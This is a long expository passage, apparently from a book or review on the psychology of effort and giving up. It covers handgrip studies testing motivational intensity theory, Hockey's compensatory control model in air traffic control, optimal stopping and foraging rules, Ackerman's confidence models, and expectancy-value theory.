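Cardiovascular measures can't show whether people do only as much as they need to, because nobody knows how much a person's blood pressure has to rise for her to memorise six syllables. Stanek and Richter (2016), in *Evidence against the primacy of energy conservation*, therefore used a task with a known requirement. Participants squeezed a handle that measured force in newtons (50 newtons is about a weak handshake and 150 a strong one). When a muscle tenses without shortening, the energy it uses is roughly proportional to the force it produces, so squeezing harder uses more energy.

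In Study 1, fifteen women first tried to squeeze hard enough to reach targets that rose from 25 to 500 newtons in steps of 25. Their strongest squeezes averaged 198 newtons, and nobody passed 299. They then did ten trials at 100 newtons and ten at 500, in random order. They saw the target on a screen before each two-second squeeze and learned afterwards whether they had reached it. Before the first task, they had been told to feel free not to squeeze if they thought a target was beyond them.

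Studies 2 and 3 added targets of 50 and 150 newtons and a reward. Participants imagined that the handle was a clogged ketchup bottle and earned 0.05 Swiss francs each time they squeezed hard enough to free it. After four practice blocks, only the fifth block counted. In Study 2 each person had the same target throughout, while in Study 3 the targets varied from trial to trial. The table gives the mean peak force in newtons for each target.

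| Study | 50 N | 100 N | 150 N | 500 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (15 women, mixed targets) | – | 135.4 | – | 75.9 |
| Study 2 (80 students, one target each) | 120.3 | 152.8 | 176.5 | 145.5 |
| Study 3 (20 students, mixed targets) | 138.4 | 156.6 | 177.5 | 68.5 |

People squeezed harder as the target force rose and less hard when the target was out of reach, as the theory predicts. But they used more force than they needed at every achievable target, and more than twice the required force when the target was 50 newtons. They also kept squeezing when the target was 500 newtons, which they could not reach. In Study 2, people who had already failed 40 times squeezed harder than those who needed only 50 newtons.

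Force at the impossible target fell much further in Studies 1 and 3 than in Study 2. Opportunity cost may explain part of the difference. Studies 1 and 3 mixed the targets, so a participant who rested on an impossible trial could save her strength for one she could win. In Study 2, a participant with an impossible target had nothing to save her strength for, and if she didn't squeeze, she could only sit and watch the screen. However, this is only a comparison between experiments, and Stanek and Richter did not design them to test this explanation.

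### Whether effort stops

For some participants, effort may have collapsed as completely as the theory says, even though the group average only halved. In Study 3, four of the 20 participants averaged less than 1 newton on the impossible trials, so they had almost entirely stopped squeezing. The other 16 must have averaged about 86 newtons. In Study 1, the standard error implies that individual averages varied by about 86 newtons around a mean of 76, which suggests a similar mixture of people who hardly squeezed and people who squeezed hard. Nobody in Study 2 gave up this way, and the lowest individual average was 52.5 newtons.

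One person can also switch between trying and not trying. Stanek and Richter (2021), in *Energy investment and motivation*, suggest this could explain the reduced responses in cardiovascular studies, where each blood pressure reading covers 15 seconds to two minutes. Someone who made a full effort on half the trials and none on the rest would look like someone who made half the effort on every trial.

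Stanek and Richter also reviewed 55 published studies with at least one condition where researchers expected participants to disengage because the task was too hard or not worth the effort. Forty gave enough information to analyse systolic pressure, and 11 gave enough to analyse the pre-ejection period. If participants had disengaged completely, both measures should have stayed at resting levels. The evidence against complete disengagement was overwhelming for systolic pressure, and the pre-ejection period data were 58 times as likely if participants had not fully disengaged as if they had. Earlier researchers probably missed this because they checked whether the response was lower than in other conditions, not whether it was zero.

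The result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. One of Stanek and Richter's reviewers pointed out that it counts against the theory only if participants believed the tasks were too hard. A test of whether effort is exactly zero can also give a decisive "no" when little effort remains. Stanek and Richter also argue that the heart can respond without a matching use of energy. They cite an experiment in which people pressed a key to avoid shocks, and their cardiovascular response was far larger than their oxygen consumption would explain. Raised blood pressure during an impossible task could therefore reflect frustration or alertness rather than effort.

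In the 2021 follow-up, Stanek and Richter tested the other reason for giving up, that success isn't worth the effort. They ran five experiments with 114 people in total, combining an easy or a difficult but achievable target with a low or a high reward. The theory predicts no effort when the target is difficult and the reward is low enough, but people squeezed hard in that condition in every experiment. In the last one, they averaged 135.7 newtons at a target of 130 for a reward of 0.0005 francs, or one centime for every 20 successes.

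If even this was enough to justify a two-second squeeze, as a defender of the theory could argue, reward should have made no difference. The theory says that importance shouldn't affect effort on easy tasks, but people squeezed 3 to 16 newtons harder on easy trials when the reward was high. Across all five experiments, the data were about 11,000 times as likely under a model in which difficulty and reward each add to effort as under one in which only difficulty matters. The separate experiments were less consistent, and reward alone explained one of them better.

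### Other explanations for the squeezing

Doubt about whether 500 newtons was impossible doesn't reconcile these results with the theory. Trying may have been reasonable for a few people. Stanek and Richter had to exclude one man from Study 2 and another from Study 3 because they reached the target, and the strongest squeeze among the remaining participants was 456 newtons. But most participants were far below the target, and in Studies 2 and 3 they saw their peak force after every squeeze. Even if they had no idea how hard the target was, the theory predicts that they would have squeezed as hard as success was worth to them. That was at least 177 newtons, the force they used for the target of 150, but they squeezed less than that.

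Participants may also have wanted to do what was expected of them, like the people who kept tearing up Orne's sheets of sums. Stanek and Richter told participants they could choose not to squeeze, but concede that this can't rule out compliance. They object that a defender could use compliance to save the theory from any result. That objection is fair if nobody tests the explanation, but researchers could test it, for example by letting people skip trials privately. Compliance would also explain why many squeezes were half-hearted, since even a weak squeeze shows a willingness to cooperate.

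People may mind squeezing for two seconds so little that a tiny chance of success, or slight relief from boredom, could make it worthwhile. But they must have minded the effort somewhat in Studies 1 and 3, because they squeezed much less when the target was out of reach.

Stanek and Richter suggest changing the theory so that people balance two motives instead of choosing between the required effort and none. People want to raise their chance of success, which takes more effort, but they also want to save energy, so they might make a small effort on a nearly hopeless task in case they get lucky. This is plausible for an anagram, where someone might see the answer at a glance, but less so for the handgrip task, because a squeeze of 70 newtons has no chance of reaching 500.

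Caution could explain some of the extra force on achievable targets, since falling short meant losing the reward, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In one of the 2021 experiments, people averaged 61 newtons in practice when told to hit 50 as precisely as possible. When they later had to reach at least 50 for a reward, they averaged 103 with a low reward and 119 with a high one.

Gendolla still describes the drop in effort as sharp, and counts more than 150 published cardiovascular studies that support the theory's basic predictions. Brinkmann, Richter and colleagues also consider these predictions well supported, but say that no one has yet incorporated the extra force into the theory. The evidence favours a weaker version of the theory, in which effort rises with difficulty and falls when success is out of reach, but does not always match what the task needs or stop altogether. We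 don't know how far the handgrip results apply to mental work, because there is no comparable measure of how much mental effort a task requires.

In a second article, *The intensity of mental effort*, Gendolla (2025) argues that people are willing to work hard when a task needs it and is worth it, and that they avoid wasted effort, not effort itself. David and colleagues conclude instead that mental effort is inherently aversive. Participants who needed to exert 50 newtons exerted more than twice that for no extra money, which would fit poorly with both views if the same happens in mental work.

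## Protecting performance by lowering effort

Motivational intensity theory makes its clearest predictions for people who can't choose their own standard, but at work people often can. An air traffic controller with too many aircraft on her screen can't leave or let two of them collide, but she can stop working out the most direct route for each one. Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, which he published in 1997 and developed in a 2013 book on fatigue, describes how people make such adjustments. It predicts that people often protect their performance on the main task by giving up other things first.

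### How the control loop works

Hockey's model has two levels of control. The lower level is a routine loop that compares performance with the goal and corrects any difference. For example, an experienced air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging assigns one of them a new altitude almost without thinking. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* explains that this takes little effort as long as the task is well learned and the controller is under little stress.

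An effort monitor detects when demand exceeds what the routine loop can handle, and a supervisory level then takes over. This level works within an effort budget, the most effort the person is currently willing to spend. Up to that limit, her effort follows demand, much as Brehm and Self would predict. At the limit, she can raise the budget and keep the goal, though *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* notes that this brings more discomfort. Or she can maintain or even cut the budget, and lower or abandon the goal.

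Suppose an air traffic controller has an effort budget of 12 units, and each aircraft takes 1 unit if she handles it carefully and 0.6 if she checks only its height (the numbers are illustrative). She can handle 10 aircraft carefully. With 16, she must either raise her budget to 16 or switch to the simpler method, which takes 9.6. With 25, even the simpler method takes 15, so she has to raise the budget, pass some aircraft to a colleague or risk a mistake. A supervisor who counted only incidents would see no difference between the days with 10 and 16 aircraft.

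Hockey treats fatigue as an emotion that helps people manage their goals, and suggests that work people choose is rarely tiring. Fatigue makes people less committed to an unrewarding goal so that they can turn to another, which is close to Kurzban and colleagues' account of effort. *Cognitive Resilience* describes effort in Hockey's model as a limited resource that long or intense stress can deplete. By 2013, however, Hockey had concluded that fatigue is not a loss of energy or resources, as Earle, Hockey and colleagues (2015) explain in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation on the effort-fatigue relationship*.

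### Costs that appear before the main task fails

Hockey called the side effects of protecting performance latent decrements, because a score on the main task doesn't reveal them. One is that people neglect secondary tasks. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load among Air Traffic Controllers*, drew on field studies in which controllers repeatedly gave up secondary objectives to meet the main ones as traffic grew. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) adds that controllers may drop peripheral tasks, leave more space between aircraft, or keep some aircraft out of their sector. This keeps the aircraft safely apart but reduces the number that can get through.

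People also switch to simpler strategies. Sperandio found that air traffic controllers in light traffic considered each aircraft's performance, its height and the geography of the area. As traffic increased, they considered fewer of these, until they looked only at the most critical information, such as height. Mogford, Guttman and colleagues (1995), who describe the study in *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control*, interpret the change as a way of regulating mental workload. Sperandio also found that controllers relaxed some of the quality standards they had set for themselves.

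The controllers may have had no choice about some of this change. Mogford and colleagues describe an experiment by Coeterier in which controllers worked out a landing order for four to seven aircraft on each of two simulated runways. Their strategies became more alike as traffic increased, and were more alike at every level of traffic for the runway with less room to manoeuvre, probably because few workable solutions remained. A lack of workable solutions explains less well why Sperandio's controllers ignored information about aircraft performance, but lack of time could explain that. A change of method under pressure therefore does not prove that someone is saving effort.

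The evidence for physiological strain, meaning the physical effects of keeping performance up, such as the rise in blood pressure that Gendolla and others measure, is less direct. *Attentional Focus and Performance Anxiety* reports that people in a simulated driving race drove faster under competition than in a neutral condition, but also said they had made more effort. Driving times alone would not have shown that extra effort. However, reported effort is not the same as strain on the body, and these drivers improved, whereas Hockey's model is mainly about people who struggle to maintain their performance.

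Earle and colleagues tested whether people prefer easy options after hard work. They trained 28 students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Automatic controllers normally kept five things, such as oxygen and temperature, within safe limits. In three 100-minute sessions on different days, one, three or all five controllers failed, and the students had to take over by hand. Some students received standard instructions, while others heard that the mission's success depended on delicate scientific experiments and on their willingness to make a great effort.

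Before and after each session, the students searched for faults in 25 networks. Each network had 30 connected points, one of them faulty, and the fault contaminated the connected points to its right. One strategy was to work out the possible faulty points from the pattern of contaminated outputs, which was demanding but took few clicks. Students could also trace back from a single contaminated output, which was easier but took more clicks, or click more or less at random. In preliminary tests people had overused the easy strategies, which took about as long as the demanding one, so Earle and colleagues added a three-second delay after every wrong click.

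Students who had received the stronger appeal used more low-effort strategies afterwards. Both groups had worked on the same simulator with the same failures, so the difference came from how they approached the work. This after-effect resembles ego depletion, which largely failed to replicate, so this result from 28 people needs replication. Still, running a spacecraft for 100 minutes is a much heavier load than resisting cookies for a few minutes, the task used in a well-known ego-depletion experiment.

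### A cost signal with two bounds

People can also do less by taking breaks. In *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, Meyniel, Safra and Pessiglione propose that a single quantity, which they call cost evidence, controls when people stop and start. It builds up steadily during effort and falls during rest. When it reaches an upper bound the person stops working, and when it reaches a lower bound she starts again. If the bounds are a distance A apart, and cost evidence rises at a rate Sₑ during effort and falls at a rate Sᵣ during rest, then

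effort time = A / Sₑ and rest time = A / Sᵣ

The researchers tested the model with 121 people in seven handgrip tasks. In three of the tasks, each with 12 people, participants first squeezed for a set time at 60% of their maximum force. After a rest, they earned money for as long as they kept up a second squeeze at the same force. When the first squeeze lasted between 1 and 10 seconds and the rest always lasted 2 seconds, people gave up the second squeeze sooner after a longer first one. When the first squeeze always lasted 7 seconds and the rest varied from 1 to 12 seconds, they kept up the second squeeze for longer after more rest. The benefit of extra rest levelled off, as we would expect if cost evidence has a lower bound.

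In the third task, people chose when to resume squeezing. They rested longer after a longer first squeeze, but not long enough to recover fully. They had only 20 seconds to both rest and squeeze again, so they may have rested less to leave time for earning.

Another 67 people squeezed a grip and rested as they chose during 30-second periods, earning money only while they were above a target force. Higher pay led to longer squeezes and shorter rests. To separate actual from expected difficulty, Meyniel and colleagues gave 15 of these people a version in which the difficulty announced on the screen did not predict the actual difficulty. A harder grip shortened their squeezes without affecting their rests, and announcing a harder grip lengthened their rests without affecting their squeezes. The evidence for this separation is modest, since the difference between the two effects on squeezing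 was at the threshold of significance (p = 0.050).

In the model, higher pay moves the bounds further apart and speeds recovery. Actual difficulty makes cost evidence build faster, while expected difficulty slows recovery. Suppose the bounds are 12 units apart, and cost evidence rises by 2 units a second during effort and falls by 3 units a second during rest. A person then squeezes for 6 seconds and rests for 4. If the grip is unexpectedly hard and cost evidence rises by 3 units a second, she squeezes for only 4 seconds but still rests for 4. If the grip is no harder but she expects it to be, and cost evidence falls by only 2 units a second, she squeezes for 6 seconds and rests for 6.

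People seem to have little insight into this signal. In the remaining task, 18 people rated how exhausted they were after squeezes of set force and length. Their ratings followed the sum of difficulty and duration, but decisions to stop in one of the free tasks followed the product, so an extra second affected the decision more when the grip was harder. Of the 16 people who named either difficulty or duration as the main influence on their ratings, 12 were wrong. The ratings and decisions came from different people squeezing at different levels of force, so the comparison isn't exact.

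Cost evidence may come from the muscles or the heart, so Meyniel's model may not apply to mental work. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* builds on Hockey's model to describe how people doing mental tasks similarly alternate between effort on the task and a more comfortable state off it. They switch during microlapses, brief rests from controlled effort. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* points out that the framework does not specify what in the brain determines when to switch. Meyniel's two bounds are one possible rule, if something like cost evidence exists for mental work.

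### Staying on a task while doing less

People often stay on a task but do less of it, so a model with only two options, staying and leaving, misses much of this behaviour. Suppose a careful job is certain to succeed and is worth 10 but takes 8 in effort, and the outside option is worth 3. Careful work has a net value of only 2, so quitting is better. If a rougher job is worth 7 and takes 3 in effort, its net value is 4, and the best choice is to stay and lower the standard.

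Lowering effort can therefore keep someone from quitting. Sperandio suggests that, to avoid sudden overload and delay the point at which they have had enough, air traffic controllers switch to methods that take less effort. Because people can try less without quitting, time on a task can overstate how hard they are trying. Someone who waits for an anagram's solution to come to mind gets the same persistence score as someone who spends the same time working through the letters.

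The controllers and students in these studies used low-effort strategies, not shortcuts. A controller who looks only at aircraft heights still has to keep the aircraft apart, and a student who clicks at random still has to find the real fault. If the controller switched off a warning so that her record showed no alarms, that would be a shortcut. None of these studies gave people an easy way to fake success, so they don't show whether a heavy workload makes shortcuts more tempting.

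### Measuring the effort budget

The main criticism of Hockey's model is that the effort budget is hard to measure independently of the behaviour it should explain. If a controller keeps up her performance in heavy traffic, we can say she raised her budget, and if her performance falls, we can say she didn't. Both results fit the model, so neither tests it. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* similarly argues that, in the wider field, theorists who explain effort by costs and benefits disagree about which costs matter most, and those who explain it by resources have not clearly defined the resource. The National Research Council also notes that mental workload "has resisted precise definition".

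The best reply is that researchers can try to change the budget without changing the workload, and predict the results in advance. The stronger appeal in the spacecraft experiment was meant to do this. Earle and colleagues predicted that it would increase effort and fatigue but not the students' ratings of demand and anxiety, whereas a higher workload would increase all four. The appeal did increase reported effort, and fatigue rose more with workload among students who had received it. It did not change their ratings of demand or anxiety. Together with the fault-finding results, these findings provide some evidence for the budget besides performance on the main task.

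The reply only partly succeeds. The students rated their own effort, and students urged to try hard may feel they should report trying hard. Meyniel's results also suggest that people are poor judges of what drives their decisions to stop. The appeal may have changed the goal as well as the budget, since it asked students to keep conditions as close as possible to the ideal, while the standard instructions asked them only to stay within the limits. An experiment like this can show that one group's budget is larger than another's, but not how large either is, so its results can't be used to predict when a particular person will lower her standard. A stricter test would hold the standard fixed, vary only the value of meeting it, and use the budget estimated at one workload to predict when people change method at another.

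## Stopping rules: good enough, best so far and time to move on

Well before Hockey, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon suggested that people adjust their standards to what they find as they search. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a house seller who receives one offer at a time and has to accept or refuse it before the next arrives. The seller can't compare all the offers, so he sets an aspiration level, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Economists now call this satisficing.

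### Good enough

Simon argued that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, because they usually can't find the best one. He estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he could cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play. A player who finds such a move can stop without looking for a better one.

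Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't, so even in a disappointing search, some option eventually becomes acceptable. But people can also respond to disappointment by looking for new options. The house seller might advertise in another town instead of dropping the price. Simon thought that more persistent people rely more on widening the search and less on lowering their standard.

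How well a fixed standard works depends on the environment in which the person is searching. An asking price of $15,000 is sensible if such offers are common, but leaves the house unsold if they are not. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, points out that the structure of the environment was one of the most important factors in Simon's theory, and that Simon took it up in a second article in 1956.

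Simon called his own principle about rising and falling aspirations vague, and it has the same weakness as Hockey's effort budget. The principle makes a testable prediction only if researchers measure the aspiration level separately or have a theory of where it should be.

### The best aspiration level

For some searches, economists can calculate where it should be. Suppose each look at a new offer costs k, the searcher knows the distribution of offers, and she can go on for as long as she likes. Let V be the value of continuing to search. After paying for one more look, she takes the offer X if it is worth more than V and otherwise keeps searching, which is still worth V. So

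V = −k + E[max(X, V)]

where E is the average over possible offers. Subtracting V from both sides gives

k = E[max(X − V, 0)]

V is her reservation value, the lowest offer she should accept. At that level, the average gain from one more look equals its cost.

If offers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the right-hand side is (100 − V)²/200. With a cost of 2 per look, V is 80. One offer in five is good enough, so she needs five looks on average, which cost 10. The offers she accepts average 90, so she nets 80 on average. If each look costs 8, V falls to 60 and she needs two and a half looks on average. If she has an outside option worth 70, she should search when a look costs 2 but not when it costs 8.

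If a searcher knows the distribution of offers and has no deadline, her reservation value stays the same however many bad offers she has seen. A run of bad luck is then no reason to settle for less or to quit, so a falling aspiration level needs another justification.

A seller with a deadline should lower her acceptance price as it approaches. In an appendix, Simon shows that the right acceptance price on any day is the price she can expect if she refuses that day's offer and chooses well afterwards. Suppose offers range evenly from 0 to 100, looking is free and she gets one offer a day. On the last day she must take whatever comes, which is worth 50 on average. The day before, she should accept anything above 50, which raises her expected price to 62.5. She should therefore hold out for at least 62.5 two days before the deadline, and at least 69.5 three days before it.

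Learning is another reason to lower the price. If the seller doesn't know the market, low offers are evidence that it is a poor one. Simon notes that calculating the right price takes almost complete information about future offers. He thinks real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in, without calculating probabilities.

### The best of a sequence

*Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017) gives the standard assumptions of the secretary problem. An employer with one job to fill interviews a known number of applicants in random order. She can't call back anyone she has rejected, and she can judge only how each applicant ranks against those she has already seen. She wins only if she hires the best of all the applicants.

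Her best strategy is to let the first 37% of applicants go and then hire the first one who is better than everyone before. To see why, suppose she lets a fraction x go and the best applicant comes later, at a point t of the way through the sequence. She reaches that applicant only if the best of the earlier ones was among those she let go, which has a probability of x/t. Adding this up over all values of t from x to 1 gives her chance of winning:

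P(win) = −x ln x

This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, and her chance of winning is then also 1/e. The formula assumes many applicants. With only ten, she should let three go, and she wins 40% of the time.

In *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, Seale and Rapoport (1997) tested how people do this. Participants saw only the applicants' ranks, updated after each new arrival, and they tended to stop too soon.

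Stopping early may be less of a mistake than it looks, because the 37% rule ignores the time and boredom of searching. Suppose that seeing every applicant would take enough time or be boring enough to cancel out a fifth of the prize's value. The best fraction of applicants to pass over before choosing then falls to 29%. An experimenter who counts only how often people pick the best applicant would record someone using the 29% cutoff as impatient.

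### When to leave for something better

A seller who accepts an offer is finished, but people often collect many small rewards from one source as it gradually runs out. According to the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate it can get overall, including the time it spends travelling.

Suppose someone picks 10√t berries in her first t minutes at a bush, and the next bush is 4 minutes away. To pick the most berries per minute overall, she should stay 4 minutes. That gives her 20 berries every 8 minutes, or 2.5 a minute, and by then her rate at the bush has also dropped to 2.5 a minute. If the next bush is 9 minutes away, she should stay 9 minutes, until her rate has dropped to 1.7 a minute. The average rate is the opportunity cost of her time, so a poorer environment should make her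 more persistent.

An animal can't do this calculation, but it may follow a simpler rule that gives a similar result. Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary task interleaving*, tested four such rules from biology on people making words from sets of seven letters. The "giving-up time" in the table is the time between the last word someone finds and their decision to switch.

| Rule for leaving | Predicted time on easy and hard letters | Predicted giving-up time |
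|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | Equal | No clear prediction |
| After a fixed number of words | Longer on hard letters | Close to zero |
| After a fixed time without a word | Longer on easy letters | Equal |
| When an allowance that each word extends runs out (Green's rule) | Longer on easy letters | Longer on hard letters |

Payne and colleagues first had 50 students work on one set of letters for ten minutes. Students found about 30 words with the easy letters and 15 with the hard ones, and both groups slowed down. From these results, the researchers estimated that someone with ten minutes for both sets should spend about 75% of the time on the easy letters.

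In the next experiment, 24 students could switch between the sets as they liked. All but one spent longer on the easy letters, but on average the students spent only 59% of their time on them. The curves that Payne and colleagues fitted to the first experiment imply that this mistake lost the students less than one word in ten minutes, so they had little chance to notice it.

The students also had longer giving-up times on the hard letters, as Green's rule predicts. Under this rule, each visit starts with an allowance of time, and each word found adds to it. If the allowance is 30 seconds and each word adds 18, a student who finds nothing leaves after 30 seconds and one who finds three words leaves after 84. A fixed limit on time without finding a word doesn't fit, because students often left after a shorter gap than one they had already sat through in the same visit.

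Green's rule also failed to explain some departures. In 26% of departures from the easy letters, students left within six seconds of finding a word, when the rule predicted they would stay. Payne and colleagues got a better fit by adding a 10% chance of switching straight after each word. Someone tracking her rate of reward has little reason to leave just after a success, but it is a convenient time to switch because she has no half-finished word to remember.

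The students paid surprisingly little attention to the alternative and seemed to judge a set mainly by how well it was going. In a third experiment, 40 students had a set of medium-difficulty letters and either the easy or the hard set. The marginal value theorem and the opportunity-cost model of effort both predict that students would leave the medium letters sooner when the other set was easy. The researchers found no sign of this, but they warn against reading much into a null result, and the medium letters were not much harder than the easy ones.

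People may use similar rules beyond word puzzles. Wilke and colleagues (2009) found that people deciding when to switch anagrams relied on the same main cues as people deciding when to switch ponds in an earlier fishing study.

### Sure enough to answer

With many problems, nobody tells the solver whether her answer is right, so she has to decide when she is sure enough. People are usually less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones, and they eventually stop even if they are still unsure. This contradicts an older model, which assumed that people work until their confidence reaches a fixed target, such as 80%. Under that model, they would be about equally confident in quick and slow answers, and someone who never reached her target would go on thinking forever.

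Rakefet Ackerman proposed a different rule in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014). In her model, people require less confidence in an answer as they spend more time on it, and they also have a time limit. For example, someone might require 90% confidence after 10 seconds, 70% after 30 seconds and 50% after a minute. If they are 60% sure, they keep working at 30 seconds but submit the answer at a minute.

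Ackerman asked participants to rate their confidence every 15 seconds as they solved problems that involved finding a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Their confidence rose as they worked, or stayed low if it had started very low. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the low confidence in slow answers, that people take slowness as a sign that a problem is hard. If slowness alone had lowered their confidence, it should have dropped during a long attempt.

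Another group could answer "I don't know". If these participants had kept to a fixed confidence target, they would have submitted only the answers that reached it. They gave up on their slowest problems, but they were still less confident in the submitted answers that had taken longer.

People who reach the time limit submit whatever they have, so very uncertain answers should all take about the same time, and the line relating confidence to time should curve. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov say that no other model predicts this curve, which they studied in problem solving and in real web searches.

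The 2014 model predicts that people give up only at the time limit, so it has trouble explaining why they sometimes quit early. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, therefore added a third rule, that people quit when their confidence is below a certain level. She tested it in three experiments with 596 people in total. In two of them, participants completed analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to ...", rated their confidence and then either submitted the answer or opted out. In most groups, a right answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and opting out carried no penalty.

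The longer people spent on an analogy, the less confident they were in the answer they submitted (average correlations between −0.29 and −0.46). Their confidence in answers they withheld had no clear relation to time in any group, so people who had spent a long time on a problem were no more reluctant to drop it than people who had just started.

A constant threshold makes sense with these payoffs, because submitting an answer is worthwhile only if it is more likely right than wrong, however long it took. But people did not adapt the threshold when the payoffs changed. One group of 63 started with a bonus of 60 pence and lost 4 pence for each wrong answer, while right answers earned nothing. They should have opted out of every problem immediately, but only one person did. On average they opted out of 23% of the problems, compared with 12% in a group with the usual payoffs, and their average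 confidence in the answers they withheld was not significantly higher.

The evidence for a constant threshold has two weaknesses. Many people opted out only a few times, and Ackerman's pooled analysis can't rule out correlations of up to about 0.3. Participants also had to choose an answer before opting out, so her results show more about when people withhold an answer they already have than about when they stop looking for one. In a pilot study, though, people opted out at similar rates when they could do so without answering first.

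The third experiment also shows a limit of the 2014 model. On general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the year the French Revolution started, people were about equally confident in their quick and slow answers. They seem to have kept a fixed standard, as the older model predicted. Nobody has explained why tasks differ in this way.

### Giving up on a long wait

People also give up on things that require only waiting. Behavioural economists usually describe this as a change of preferences. For example, someone starts a diet because she values being thinner more than eating cake, but abandons it when the cake is in front of her. Kable, in *Rational temporal predictions can underlie apparent failures to delay gratification*, proposes that in cases like abandoned diets and unused gym memberships, the person may instead have learned something from the time that has passed.

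Suppose she can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one that will arrive at an unknown time. She should continue waiting while

h(t) × (R − r) > w

Here h(t) is the chance per minute that the larger reward will arrive, given that she has already waited t minutes. R and r are the values of the larger and smaller rewards, and w is the value she loses per minute of waiting. If h(t) falls over time, she should wait for a while and then give up.

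Suppose, for illustration, that h(t) is 2/(5 + t), the larger reward is worth 10 units more than the smaller one, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1 unit. At the start she can expect to wait 5 minutes, so waiting is well worth it. After 15 minutes without the reward, she can expect to wait another 20, so she should quit. If the delay were instead equally likely to be anything up to 10 minutes, the expected wait would also start at 5 minutes, but it would get shorter as she waited, so she should never quit. Two people who start with the same expected wait can therefore both be right when one quits and the other stays.

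McGuire and Kable applied this reasoning to the marshmallow test in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*. The test offers a child one treat now or a better one if she waits for the experimenter to come back, without telling her how long that will take. Psychologists have generally taken giving up as a sign of limited self-control. McGuire and Kable showed that their model could account for the differences between children if the children had different beliefs about the delay.

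Fitting the model this way can't show that a particular child quit because of her forecast, since we could explain any waiting time by choosing suitable beliefs. But McGuire and Kable also asked people to predict how long delays would last. In several everyday situations, they found the pattern the argument depends on: the longer people had already waited, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be.

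### Searching without knowing the odds

The optimal rules for selling a house and waiting for a reward require knowing how offers or delays are distributed. The secretary problem removes this requirement by using only the applicants' ranks, but that also keeps people from learning what a good applicant looks like. Seale and Rapoport's participants did not improve with practice.

Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, in *Learning To Stop Searching*, instead showed people the actual values and let them search repeatedly from the same distribution. Within a few rounds, the thousands of players improved dramatically and came close to optimal play. Bad stopping in the classic experiments may therefore reflect the task more than people's ability. But the chance to learn the distribution can't fully explain the improvement. Goldstein and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people had full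 information about the distribution and still did not improve, even in one that offered extra feedback and money.

These rules are even harder to apply to an anagram, because there is nothing between solving it and failing. A seller who sees only low offers learns about the market and can accept less, but someone who has tried twenty arrangements of the letters has no second-best solution to accept. She also can't tell from her failures whether the anagram is hard or impossible. Payne's students could judge a set of letters by how quickly they found words, but with a single anagram the rate is zero until she solves it. Whether she should continue therefore depends on how likely she thinks she is to solve it.

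## Belief in success: self-efficacy, unsolvable puzzles and grit

In the 1950s, the psychologist John Atkinson built a theory of motivation on expectancy, which is how likely a person thinks she is to succeed. He multiplied expectancy by the value of succeeding, much as the baseline rule multiplies p by R. But he let the value vary with difficulty, because people take more pride in solving a hard puzzle than an easy one and are more ashamed of failing at an easy one.

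### Expectancy and value

If P is the believed chance of success, Atkinson set the pride in succeeding at 1 − P and the shame of failing at P. The pull of a task is then

S × P × (1 − P) − F × (1 − P) × P = (S − F) × P(1 − P)

where S is how much the person wants to succeed and F is how much she fears failing. P(1 − P) is highest when P is one half. Someone whose hope outweighs her fear is therefore most attracted to a task when she has an even chance of success. For someone whose fear outweighs her hope, an even chance is the worst, and she stays only for some other reason, such as wanting to please the experimenter.

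In 1961, Feather used this theory to predict how long men would persist at an insoluble puzzle. He told some that it was easy and others that it was very difficult, and let them leave it for another puzzle. A man who thinks he has a 70% chance of solving the puzzle starts with P(1 − P) at 0.21. After a few failures he may put his chance at 50%, which raises P(1 − P) to 0.25, so if he is hopeful he should want to continue more than he did at the start. If he starts with a 5% chance, P(1 − P) is about 0.05 and each failure lowers it. Hopeful men should therefore persist longer at the "easy" puzzle. Fearful men should persist longer at the "very difficult" one, because each early failure at the "easy" puzzle makes it more threatening, while failing at a very difficult puzzle brings little shame.

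Feather found this pattern, although he had fewer than ten men in each group. Men with a strong achievement motive and little test anxiety persisted longer when they thought the puzzle was easy, and anxious men with a weak achievement motive persisted longer when they thought it was very difficult. The baseline rule with a fixed reward can't explain the anxious men's behavior, since under that rule a lower p should make everyone quit sooner.

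Feather later compared these two types again in an experiment with 60 men. He found that those who were more confident of succeeding at the start persisted longer at the "very difficult" task. This fits what Atkinson's theory predicts for hopeful men, but it also fits the simpler view that people persist when they expect to succeed.

Other parts of the theory have held up less well. Later researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce Atkinson's 1958 finding that people perform best when their chance of success is moderate. Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*, suggested that the key factor is how people explain their results. People with a stronger achievement motive were more likely to take personal credit for success, but they did not clearly differ from people with a weaker motive in how much they blamed themselves for failure.

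### Confidence in one's own ability

Albert Bandura, who introduced self-efficacy in 1977, drew a distinction much like Brehm and Self's. He separated self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the right actions, from outcome expectation, the belief that those actions will work. If a student gives herself a 50% chance of doing enough revision for an exam, and a 90% chance that the revision will work if she does it, her p is 45%. Bandura argued that people with higher self-efficacy set harder goals, try harder and persist longer after setbacks.

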